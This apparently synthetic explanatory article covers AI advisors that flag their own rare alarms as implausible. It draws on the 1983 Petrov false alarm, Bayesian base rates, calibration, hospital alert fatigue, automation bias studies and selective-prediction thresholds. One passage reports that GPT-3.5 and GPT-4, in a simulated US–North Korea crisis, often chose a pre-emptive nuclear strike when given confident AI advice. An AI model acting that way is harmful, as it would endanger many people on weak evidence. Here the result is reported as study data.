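# Training AI advisors to flag that their own alarming output is implausible

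## The problem and the arithmetic of rare alarms

An AI advisor is a system that gives reports or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. It may be a classifier reading sensor data, a language model reading documents, or both together. Some advisors watch for rare disasters, such as a missile attack or the start of an epidemic, and give an alarm, which is an output reporting that one is happening or about to happen. Most of these alarms are false, and an advisor can give a false alarm with high confidence. One remedy is to train the advisor to attach a plausibility flag, a statement that the alarm is probably wrong and why. The decision-maker still receives the alarm, but an advisor trained this way may also flag a real emergency as implausible.

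### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) a siren, a red screen reading "launch", and a reliability rating of "highest" for the alert. Four more launches followed, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After twenty-three minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

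Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert. The best known is that the attack was too small. His training had led him to expect a massive first strike, and Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." The satellite system was also new. *Nuclear War* (2004), Libak's long interview with Petrov, describes it as still so "raw" that engineers like him had to work out what its data meant. He also told Libak that the monitors at the command station showed no trail of fire, and according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual either. His oddest reason was that the alert was too good. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure a signal could do that under the circumstances.

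These memories date from a decade or more after the event, and they do not all agree. A sceptical Russian account, PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), points out that Petrov said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use what the monitor operators saw, and in others that he made his decision because of their silence. His argument from the five missiles varies less between interviews. Even so, he told the BBC that he had never been sure, and he put the odds at 50-50.

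The likely cause was sunlight, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out from the geometry in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The satellite on watch was almost 32,000 km above northern Europe, and when the alarm sounded it was in line with the sun and the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. High clouds over Malmstrom could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to resemble a missile's exhaust. Forden and his colleagues call this a guess, and it depends on clouds that they infer. The designers had chosen a grazing angle of view to keep reflected sunlight out, but near the equinox that angle let it in. An alarm of this kind is an artifact, meaning that it came from a fault in the sensor, data, context or model rather than from a real event.

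Accounts differ on how near this came to war. The BBC's article treats a retaliatory strike as almost certain if the leadership had believed the alarm. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, said in Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018) that the Soviet procedure was to wait and see, and that the worst outcome would have been a preliminary command putting the nuclear forces in readiness. The PIR Center's article quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches. Podvig grants that nobody knows, but his version seems more likely for the alarm that actually occurred, because it rests on how the Soviet command worked, while the BBC's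 rests on what frightened leaders might have done.

Petrov's screen showed only launches and a reliability rating. He had to supply the reasons for doubt himself, namely that the system was new, that an opening strike of five missiles made little military sense, and that the people at the monitors had seen nothing. Libak says Petrov and his crew had 8 to 10 minutes. Petrov's telephone call then served as a plausibility flag. By Libak's account, the alarm had already gone automatically to the next level of command, and Petrov added the judgement that it was false.

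The task is to make the advisor state such doubts itself, together with the alarm. An advisor may be able to do this, because each of Petrov's reasons can be put into words and most of them into numbers. Mamrov (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, reports that Vladimir Putin retold the story in October 2026 and claimed that any algorithm would have classed the signal as clear grounds for a retaliatory strike. That is roughly true of the software of 1983, but not necessarily of every advisor.

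### Bayes' theorem

How much doubt an alarm deserves depends first on how rare the event is. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relation. Write E for the event and A for the alarm:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

P(E | A) is the probability that the event is real, given the alarm. Over many alarms, it is the share that turn out to be real, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. P(E) is the base rate, or how often the event occurs in cases like this one, with or without an alarm. P(A | E) is the chance of an alarm when the event is real, and P(A | not E) is the chance of an alarm when it is not.

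Suppose an advisor reads 1,000 reports, one of which describes the event. The advisor misses no real events, so it flags that report, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999, or about ten. About ten of its eleven alarms are then false, so its positive predictive value is about 9%, even though most people would call it 99% accurate.

Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, works through nearly the same case for language models that search the day's news for an event expected a few times a decade. He assumes the models also miss 1% of real events, and finds that ten of every eleven alarms are false. Catching the missed events would hardly help the person reading the alarms, because it would raise the positive predictive value only from 9.0% to 9.1%. His 1% error rate comes from a leaderboard for summarising short documents, and he calls it optimistic for this use.

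The theorem has a second form, in odds, which is handier for reasoning about a single alarm:

P(E | A) / P(not E | A) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(A | E) / P(A | not E)]

The odds after the alarm equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the event is real than if it is not. For the detector above, the ratio is 100% divided by 1%, or 100. The odds before the alarm were 1 to 999. The odds after it are therefore 100 to 999, or about 1 to 10, so the event is still improbable.

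The same detector gives very different alarms as the event becomes rarer:

| Base rate | Odds before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 100 to 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 99,999 | 100 to 99,999 | 0.1% |

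At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to be right half the time, so the detector can wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 ordinary reports. For its alarms to be right nine times in ten, it can wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,000.

Further evidence can make the event probable, because likelihood ratios multiply. If a second detector, also with a ratio of 100, raises the same alarm, the odds go from about 1:10 to about 10:1. This works only if the two detectors fail for unrelated reasons. Strictly, the second ratio must compare the probability of the second alarm, given the first, with and without the event. If a single fault sets off both detectors, that ratio is close to 1 and the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

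In the 1983 alarm, it was easy to mistake five reported launches for five independent pieces of evidence. Forden and colleagues think that clouds reflected the same sunlight one after another, which would make the later reports nearly as likely without an attack as with one. The on-screen warning still grew more severe as the reports came in. The 28 or 29 checks may have had the same weakness, if they all examined the same bright signal.

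The absence of a signal also has a likelihood ratio. Forden and colleagues estimate that ground radar gave at most 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30. For roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would therefore have shown nothing whether or not missiles were in the air. Petrov had to decide sooner than that, so the lack of a radar detection should have changed his judgment very little. The missing trail on the monitors was better evidence, since by Libak's account Petrov had watched many American launches and a real missile normally left one.

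The two largest considerations in Petrov's case were that a war with only five missiles was unlikely and that the new system might be faulty. Weighing them means comparing an attack with an artifact as explanations of the same signal, a calculation that belongs with the checks for artifacts.

### Confidence, calibration and the plausibility of one alarm

People run together three different things when they ask whether an alarm is trustworthy.

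The model's confidence is the number or phrase it attaches to an output, such as "99%", "highest" or "almost certainly". The model computes it from the input, and it often reflects little more than how closely the input resembles examples of the event the model has seen.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies across a large set of outputs, so a single output cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance and about 70% of those events happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level.

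An alarm's plausibility is the probability that the event it describes is happening now, given everything known, including the base rate, whether the scenario makes sense, and whether something is wrong with the input. A model's stated confidence can be high and its calibration record excellent even when the current alarm is almost certainly false.

Suppose the detector from the example reads 100,000 reports, of which 100 describe the event, and attaches "99% sure" to every answer, alarm or no alarm. It flags all 100 real events, wrongly flags 999 of the other reports, and correctly passes over the remaining 98,901. Overall, 99,001 of its 100,000 answers are right, or 99.0%, which almost exactly matches its stated confidence.

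The detector's accuracy differs between its two answers. Its "no event" answers are always right, so "99% sure" is slightly too low. Its "event" answers are right 100 times in 1,099, or 9%, so "99% sure" is far too high. The two errors cancel in the average because "no event" answers outnumber alarms ninety to one. Measuring calibration over all cases therefore gives very little information about the alarms.

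The mix of cases in the test set can also mislead. Developers often test a detector on equal numbers of events and non-events, since otherwise they would have few events to look at. On 500 of each, the same detector gives 500 true alarms and 5 false ones, so its alarms are right 99% of the time and a stated confidence of 99% is accurate. When the event occurs once in 1,000 reports, the unchanged detector's alarms are right only 9% of the time.

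Measuring calibration on the alarms alone, at the real base rate, would expose both problems, but for many disasters there are too few real cases to do this. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that this is true of AI in nuclear early warning. There is little data from nuclear crises, and crisis data differs from peacetime data, so a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals. An advisor could be well calibrated for years in ordinary conditions without ever having been tested in a crisis.

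Alarms are also an unrepresentative sample of a detector's inputs. A fault that affects one input in ten thousand barely changes the detector's overall performance. But if that fault sets off the alarm, and the real event is a hundred times rarer, nearly every alarm comes from the fault. Forden notes that the alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields in September 1983 may have been the first since the system went into operation the year before. If so, the system's performance record before that night could not have included the condition that set off the alarm.

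### Two opposite errors

An advisor that can flag its own alarms can make two kinds of error, and every method of producing flags has to address both. It can deliver a false alarm without a flag, so that someone acts on a disaster that isn't happening or, after enough false alarms, stops paying attention (alert fatigue). It can also flag a real emergency as false, so that the person in charge hesitates or does nothing.

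A single accuracy figure is not enough to evaluate an advisor, because an advisor can score high by flagging every alarm. In the example, an advisor that marks each alarm "probably false" is right ten times in eleven, but it also wrongly casts doubt on every real event and gives the reader no information beyond the base rate.

Judging an advisor's flags requires two rates, the share of false alarms it flags and the share of real ones it flags. If an advisor flags 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones among the 1,099 alarms from the 100,000 reports, about 100 false alarms and 90 real ones remain unflagged. An unflagged alarm is then real nearly half the time, up from 9% for alarms overall. Of the 909 or so flagged alarms, ten are real. The flags help the person on duty prioritize if flagged alarms still get checked, but if flagged alarms are ignored in practice, one real emergency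 in ten is missed.

Petrov's best argument could have led to a mistake in either direction. If the United States had fired only five missiles, he would have dismissed a real attack by the same reasoning. The argument also would not have helped with the false alarm of 9 November 1979, when displays at American command posts showed a plausible scenario, the massive Soviet strike that their officers had learned to fear. Someone had put a realistic training tape into the warning computer by mistake. Forden recounts that the officers checked the raw satellite data and asked the radar stations, found no sign of missiles from either, and cancelled the alert within minutes.

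## How false alarms change the people who receive them

People who receive mostly false alarms may learn to respond slowly or not at all, and so miss a real event. This is the cry-wolf effect, which hospital researchers usually call alert fatigue. Conversely, if an advisor has always been right before, people may follow its alarm even when other evidence in front of them suggests it is wrong, a mistake called automation bias.

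The cry-wolf effect appears in laboratories as well as workplaces. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* notes that in psychology experiments, people who face many false alarms quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, mention one possible mechanism, probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as doing so proves useful. The advisor in the earlier example gives ten false alarms for every real one, so a person matching probabilities would respond to about one alarm in eleven and, if the alarms all looked alike, would miss most of the real ones.

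Most of the evidence from working life comes from hospitals, where software records each alert and what the clinician did about it.

### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Writers on alert fatigue often say that doctors override 49% to 96% of these warnings. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers, only nine of which gave override rates.

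The two ends of the range are override rates for different kinds of alert. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a doctoral thesis (Van der Sijs, 2009), reprints the review with its table of results. The 49% matches the low end of the results from a five-year study of allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, where the override rate for definite allergies rose to 73%. The 96% matches a result from a study of Boston primary care and applies only to drug interactions of medium severity.

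The range of 49% to 96% also leaves out some lower figures. Doctors at one hospital overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses, which the reviewers treat as an exception. In Montreal, doctors overrode 35% of interaction alerts and 43% of warnings that a drug was unsuitable for the patient, but the reviewers attribute these low rates to how that study sorted its alerts. The range is therefore a rough description of a few early systems, and doctors evidently do heed some warnings.

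Later figures are no lower. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports the highest rate, with prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama overriding 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in a year.

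### When an override is correct

A high override rate doesn't by itself show fatigue, because the doctor may be right. Perhaps the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, or there is no reasonable alternative and the doctor plans to monitor the patient. Many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed had pharmacists or physicians go back through the charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. One of them, by Nanji and colleagues, covered American outpatient practices from 2009 to 2011 and shows how little the override rate reveals:

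| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Cheaper or preferred substitute | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were justified and almost none of the kidney overrides were. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed that it had two different problems, since its allergy alerts were mostly worthless and its clinicians were dismissing kidney alerts that mostly deserved attention.

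Reviewers in different studies disagree about some types of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years, after the practices had screened out many unimportant warnings. It sampled 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate, compared with Nanji's 12%. The other 158 overrides put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

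Harm from overrides seems to be uncommon. According to van der Sijs and colleagues, patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides in three studies. In two of those studies, researchers also judged whether heeding the alert could have prevented the harm. They found that it could have in 0.8% of overrides in one study and in none in the other.

A doctor can be right to override an alert without having thought about it. When most alerts are false, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread will usually be right, and a chart reviewer will judge most of those overrides appropriate. Chart review therefore measures the quality of the alerts at least as much as the doctors' attention to them.

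In the Alabama data, the patient had already received the drug in 70% of the alerts, and in 52% the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Most of the alerts were therefore probably false, and overriding them was reasonable. But prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when there was a record of an earlier dose and 98.8% when there was none, which suggests they weren't weighing this history. They overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the reaction could be life-threatening.

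Such a flat response looks like habit. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it. Another possible explanation is that the remaining alerts were nearly as worthless as the rest. About 90% of all the alerts concerned a drug other than the recorded allergen, usually a related one. Choosing between these explanations would require a chart review of the alerts with no earlier dose on record.

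### Separating fatigue from judgement

To tell whether people ignore alerts out of fatigue or judgement, a study has to establish which alerts deserved a response, and then test whether people respond worse to those alerts as they receive more of the other alerts.

Ancker and colleagues followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to 2013, during which the clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The likelihood fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy does not explain the decline. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts,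 so that rate had little room to fall.

Fatigue could explain this, but so could good judgement, because a clinician who has already considered and rejected a reminder usually has little reason to consider it again. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, so they could not check which overrides were correct. They also compared different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways, though the result held after they adjusted for how ill the patients were.

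Better evidence comes from two smaller studies that Ancker and colleagues cite. In one, Miller and colleagues (2011) had experts review overrides of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin and identify the inappropriate ones. Inappropriate overrides were associated only with the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Good judgement cannot explain these overrides, since the reviewers had already judged them to be wrong. In the other, a trial by Baseman and colleagues (2013), health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, their odds of remembering what a message was about were 41% lower. Forgetting a message is not a considered decision to reject it. But the trial randomized only the delivery method, not the number of messages, so something other than volume may explain the difference.

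Laboratory simulation is another way to separate the two. Van der Sijs gave hospital doctors invented patient cases with various alerts, without telling them the study's real purpose, then watched how they handled each alert and interviewed them straight afterwards. The doctors made some of their errors automatically, without conscious attention. This method shows what a doctor was thinking, which override logs don't record, but it covers only a small number of doctors, who know they are in an experiment.

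The evidence is mixed. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, although few studies reported both figures, and their hospitals and software differed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were removed. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate even if nobody pays more attention to the rest.

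It is also unclear whether people tire of a particular alert over time. Ancker and colleagues studied six newly introduced reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That was a flu vaccination reminder, so the season was a more likely cause than fatigue. But they also cite a study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out. There is better evidence that people respond less when they receive more alerts or when a larger share of the alerts are repeats.

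Interviews suggest that the term "alert fatigue" covers several different states. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognised alerts by a title or colour and dismissed them half-read, and many of these doctors did not feel tired by it. A third group did read the alerts and grew tired from the effort of working out what each one meant. After a mistake, some doctors broke the habit of clicking through alerts, but it tended to return. Newton and colleagues conclude that, because fatigue is a state of mind, override rates are a poor substitute for asking people about it.

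### Alarms at the bedside

Patient monitors resemble a disaster-watching advisor more closely than prescribing software does, because they watch continuously for a dangerous event. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) advises against grouping monitor alarms with prescribing alerts, since the signals come from different sources and call for different actions. Researchers measure how long nurses take to respond to a monitor, because a nurse who ignores one leaves no record like the click a doctor makes to override a prescribing alert.

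For *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital, involving 38 nurses and 100 children. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, required action, according to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*. The median response time, after statistical adjustment, was 10.4 minutes.

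HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when the monitor signalled a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes otherwise. They were evidently triaging alarms sensibly, by what each was likely to mean. But their response time also grew by 15% with each hour of the shift. This is harder to defend as judgement, because alarms don't become less important as a shift goes on, and it seems to reflect tiredness.

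Other hospitals have similar trouble. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, usually too short to reflect a lasting decline. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors. Thirty reported mainly bad effects, 14 good ones and four a mixture. Staff in some hospitals switched the alarms off, which removes the real warnings along with the false ones.

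### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, trace it to Mosier and colleagues' studies of accidents in which pilots had relied too heavily on flight management systems. The pilots used the computer's suggestion as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves.

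An experiment by Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, put people in a position much like Petrov's. The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. The first four crises were practice, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which Tao had written for the experiment but participants believed came from a language model trained on military data. The AI was right in all four practice crises for one of these groups, while for the other it failed once, giving an unreasonably high risk for a plainly mild crisis.

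In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly safe, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had always been right, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen theirs fail. The AI's assessment supposedly rested only on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves.

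The result is striking but rests on very few people. The percentages fit 11 launches among 35 people, three among 34 and four among 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. The work is an undergraduate thesis based on a survey, in which a launch has no consequences. About 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only one of the five crises tested the bias. No group had a human adviser, so people may have been deferring to confident advice in general rather than to a machine in particular. Tao acknowledges these limits and suggests that the bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because people would take more care, or stronger, because of stress and years of good experience with the system.

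The failure during practice appears to have removed the bias, as the third group launched about as rarely as people with no AI. But the experiment tested only a wrong warning, so it cannot show whether the same distrust would have led these people to dismiss a correct one if the indicators had looked safe during a real attack.

Tao also ran the crises on two language models of the time, ten times per condition. With a reliable AI adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four, up from none for both. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are only of historical interest.

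People can also trust an advisor too much and too little in the same sitting. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 adults in the United Kingdom to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as extremely common and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. They did this 60 times with a model trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 times with one whose training cases were about 90% dengue. The second model suggested dengue far too readily as a result, much like a detector trained mostly on disasters. With both models, exactly half of the advice was correct.

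The skewed training data doubled the odds that participants chose dengue over a cold after seeing the advice. As the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice, so they had apparently picked up the model's bias. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was correct, they switched only 12% of the time with the skewed model, compared with 55% with the balanced one. They were better at resisting the skewed model's errors, keeping their own correct answer 75% of the time, compared with 58% with the balanced model.

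Von Felten and colleagues read this as base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common something is, with the human and the machine making each other worse. The rise in dengue diagnoses supports this reading, but the low rate of switching is more ambiguous. The researchers drew the patients from artificial data with as many dengue cases as colds, although they had told participants that dengue was very rare. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis for that reason was reasoning well, but could still count as wrongly ignoring the AI.

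Mikhaylova and colleagues go further, proposing that over-reliance on AI is itself a kind of base-rate neglect. They suggest that people confuse the share of real events a system catches with its positive predictive value, the chance that a given alarm is real. With the detector in the earlier example, people would take that chance to be nearly 100% when it is 9%. Mikhaylova's team also proposes an interface that first asks users for their own estimate and then calculates the combined probability, but they had not yet tested it. Their explanation of over-reliance fits users who trust a detector's advertised accuracy better than it fits Tao's participants, who were generalising from watching the AI succeed four times out of four.

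### Fewer alarms, and visible doubt about the rest

These findings give designers of AI advisors good reason to remove worthless alarms, beginning with repeats. Ancker and colleagues recommend not repeatedly showing a clinician the same alert for the same patient, and Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could perhaps drop 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, if further work shows this is safe. The equivalent in 1983 would have been for the warning system to report five detections from one patch of sky as a single doubtful event, without raising the warning level each time.

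However, cutting false alarms makes people more likely to believe the ones that remain. An advisor that stays quiet for years and is right whenever anyone can check will earn the kind of trust that Tao's first AI group had, but its next alarm may be false. The better its record, the more the person on duty needs to see the reasons for doubt next to the alarm, because they will no longer know those reasons from experience.

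The doubt an advisor expresses must also vary from one alarm to the next. If every alarm carries the same sentence about possible error, people will learn to skip it, as Newton's doctors skipped alerts they recognized by colour. Even useful detail can have an unwelcome effect. When van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to drug alerts, doctors were better informed but also overrode more of them. That is an improvement only if the extra alerts they overrode were ones they should have overridden, and a plausibility flag should be judged the same way.

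## When to raise, flag or withhold an alarm

Once an advisor has estimated how likely its alarm is to be real, it needs a rule for acting on the estimate. Engineers first solved a simpler version of this problem, in which a machine either classifies an item or leaves it to a person.

### Chow's reject rule

Chow, a researcher at IBM, described the best rule for declining in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine finds its most probable answer. If that answer isn't probable enough, the machine rejects the case, meaning that it gives no answer. How probable is enough depends on costs. Suppose a correct answer costs w_c, an error w_e and a rejection w_r, and the most probable answer has a chance q of being wrong. Answering then costs (1 − q) × w_c + q × w_e on average, so rejecting is cheaper when

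q > (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c)

The same ratio appears in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 100 for an error and 20 for abstaining, the machine should abstain whenever its answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

For two classes, such as "event" and "no event", *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses the rule as two bounds. With the costs above, the machine answers "event" if the probability of an event is over 80%, answers "no event" if it is under 20%, and rejects anything in between. The bounds are symmetrical because this version assigns the same cost to both kinds of error. That would be a bad policy for disasters, since an attack with a 15% chance of being real would get a plain "no event".

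Chow's rule rejects the fewest cases for any given error rate, provided the machine has the right probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these are rarely known in real problems. When the estimates are wrong, Chow's rule is no longer optimal, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class. An alarm needs separate thresholds anyway, because a missed disaster and a false alarm do very different amounts of harm.

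### Coverage and selective risk

Researchers now call this approach selective prediction. A system can decline when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, or developers can train the model itself to decide when to decline or delegate, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) do in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*.

Two numbers describe a selective model. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define them with a function g(x) that equals 1 if the model answers case x and 0 if it declines:

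coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(x) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over all cases, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifier correctly labeled about 93.5% of a standard set of small photographs. When they limited its error rate to 1%, it still answered for 78% of them.

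Accuracy and coverage (the share of questions a model answers) mean little separately, so a fair comparison of two models' accuracy holds coverage fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model's higher accuracy doesn't show that it is more careful, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

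Rare events cause the same problem here as they did for calibration. The detector from the earlier example would meet a 1% risk target without declining any cases, even though 91% of its alarms are false. A useful target therefore has to cover alarms separately.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

If a developer tries many thresholds on test data and keeps the one that lets the model answer the most cases within the error target, that threshold may have met the target only by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) offers a way to account for this.

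The method uses a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers held out for this purpose. For each question, it records the language model's uncertainty and whether the model answered incorrectly. The K candidate thresholds are fixed before the results are known. For each threshold, the method counts the answers the model would give and the errors among them, then computes an upper confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the true error rate. It chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there isn't one, it reports that the target is unattainable.

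Each bound has at most a δ/K chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, any threshold the method returns meets the target. This holds even if the measure of uncertainty is poor, although the model will then answer fewer questions.

Suppose we test one candidate threshold and the model gets ten of 200 answers wrong, an observed error rate of 5%. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is about 8%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This gives an upper bound of almost 14%, so the threshold misses the target.

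In Dong and Shinnou's experiments, the small model Qwen2.5-7B got 21% of a set of common-sense questions wrong. With a 10% error target and the exact bound, it answered 77% of the questions and got 9.2% of those wrong. A weaker model, Vicuna-7B, got 41% wrong, and no threshold met a 5% target in any of 100 random splits of the data.

These experiments tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing δ among them, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover. Such details can matter. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to another published rule, in which the chosen threshold exceeds its error target even though nothing about the data has changed. As that rule loosens the threshold, right answers lower its running total of risk and wrong answers raise it, so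 picking the loosest threshold that looks acceptable can favour one that looks good by chance.

The guarantee also needs enough examples. Even if a model makes no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate doesn't fall below 10% until there are 29 cases, or below 1% until there are 299. To certify that an advisor wrongly dismisses fewer than one real emergency in ten, a developer would need at least 29 independent real emergencies, all handled correctly, but there are no real examples of a nuclear missile attack.

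### When conditions change

All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration cases and future cases are alike enough that no one could tell if they were shuffled together. A new sensor or a developing crisis can break this assumption.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the questions or the prompt change after a threshold for answering has been set. They set the threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, so that the error rate would exceed 10% in no more than 5% of trials. When they then made half of the test questions hard, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with one model and 32% with another. The first model's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these trials probably exceeded the limit only slightly. Changing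 the prompt had a larger effect. When they asked the model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but also reduced the share of questions the model answered from 67% to 36%.

For two of the three models, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the failures that occurred when the mix of questions changed. This works only for groups that the developer knows about and has examples of. Salem's team set a minimum of 30 examples per group.

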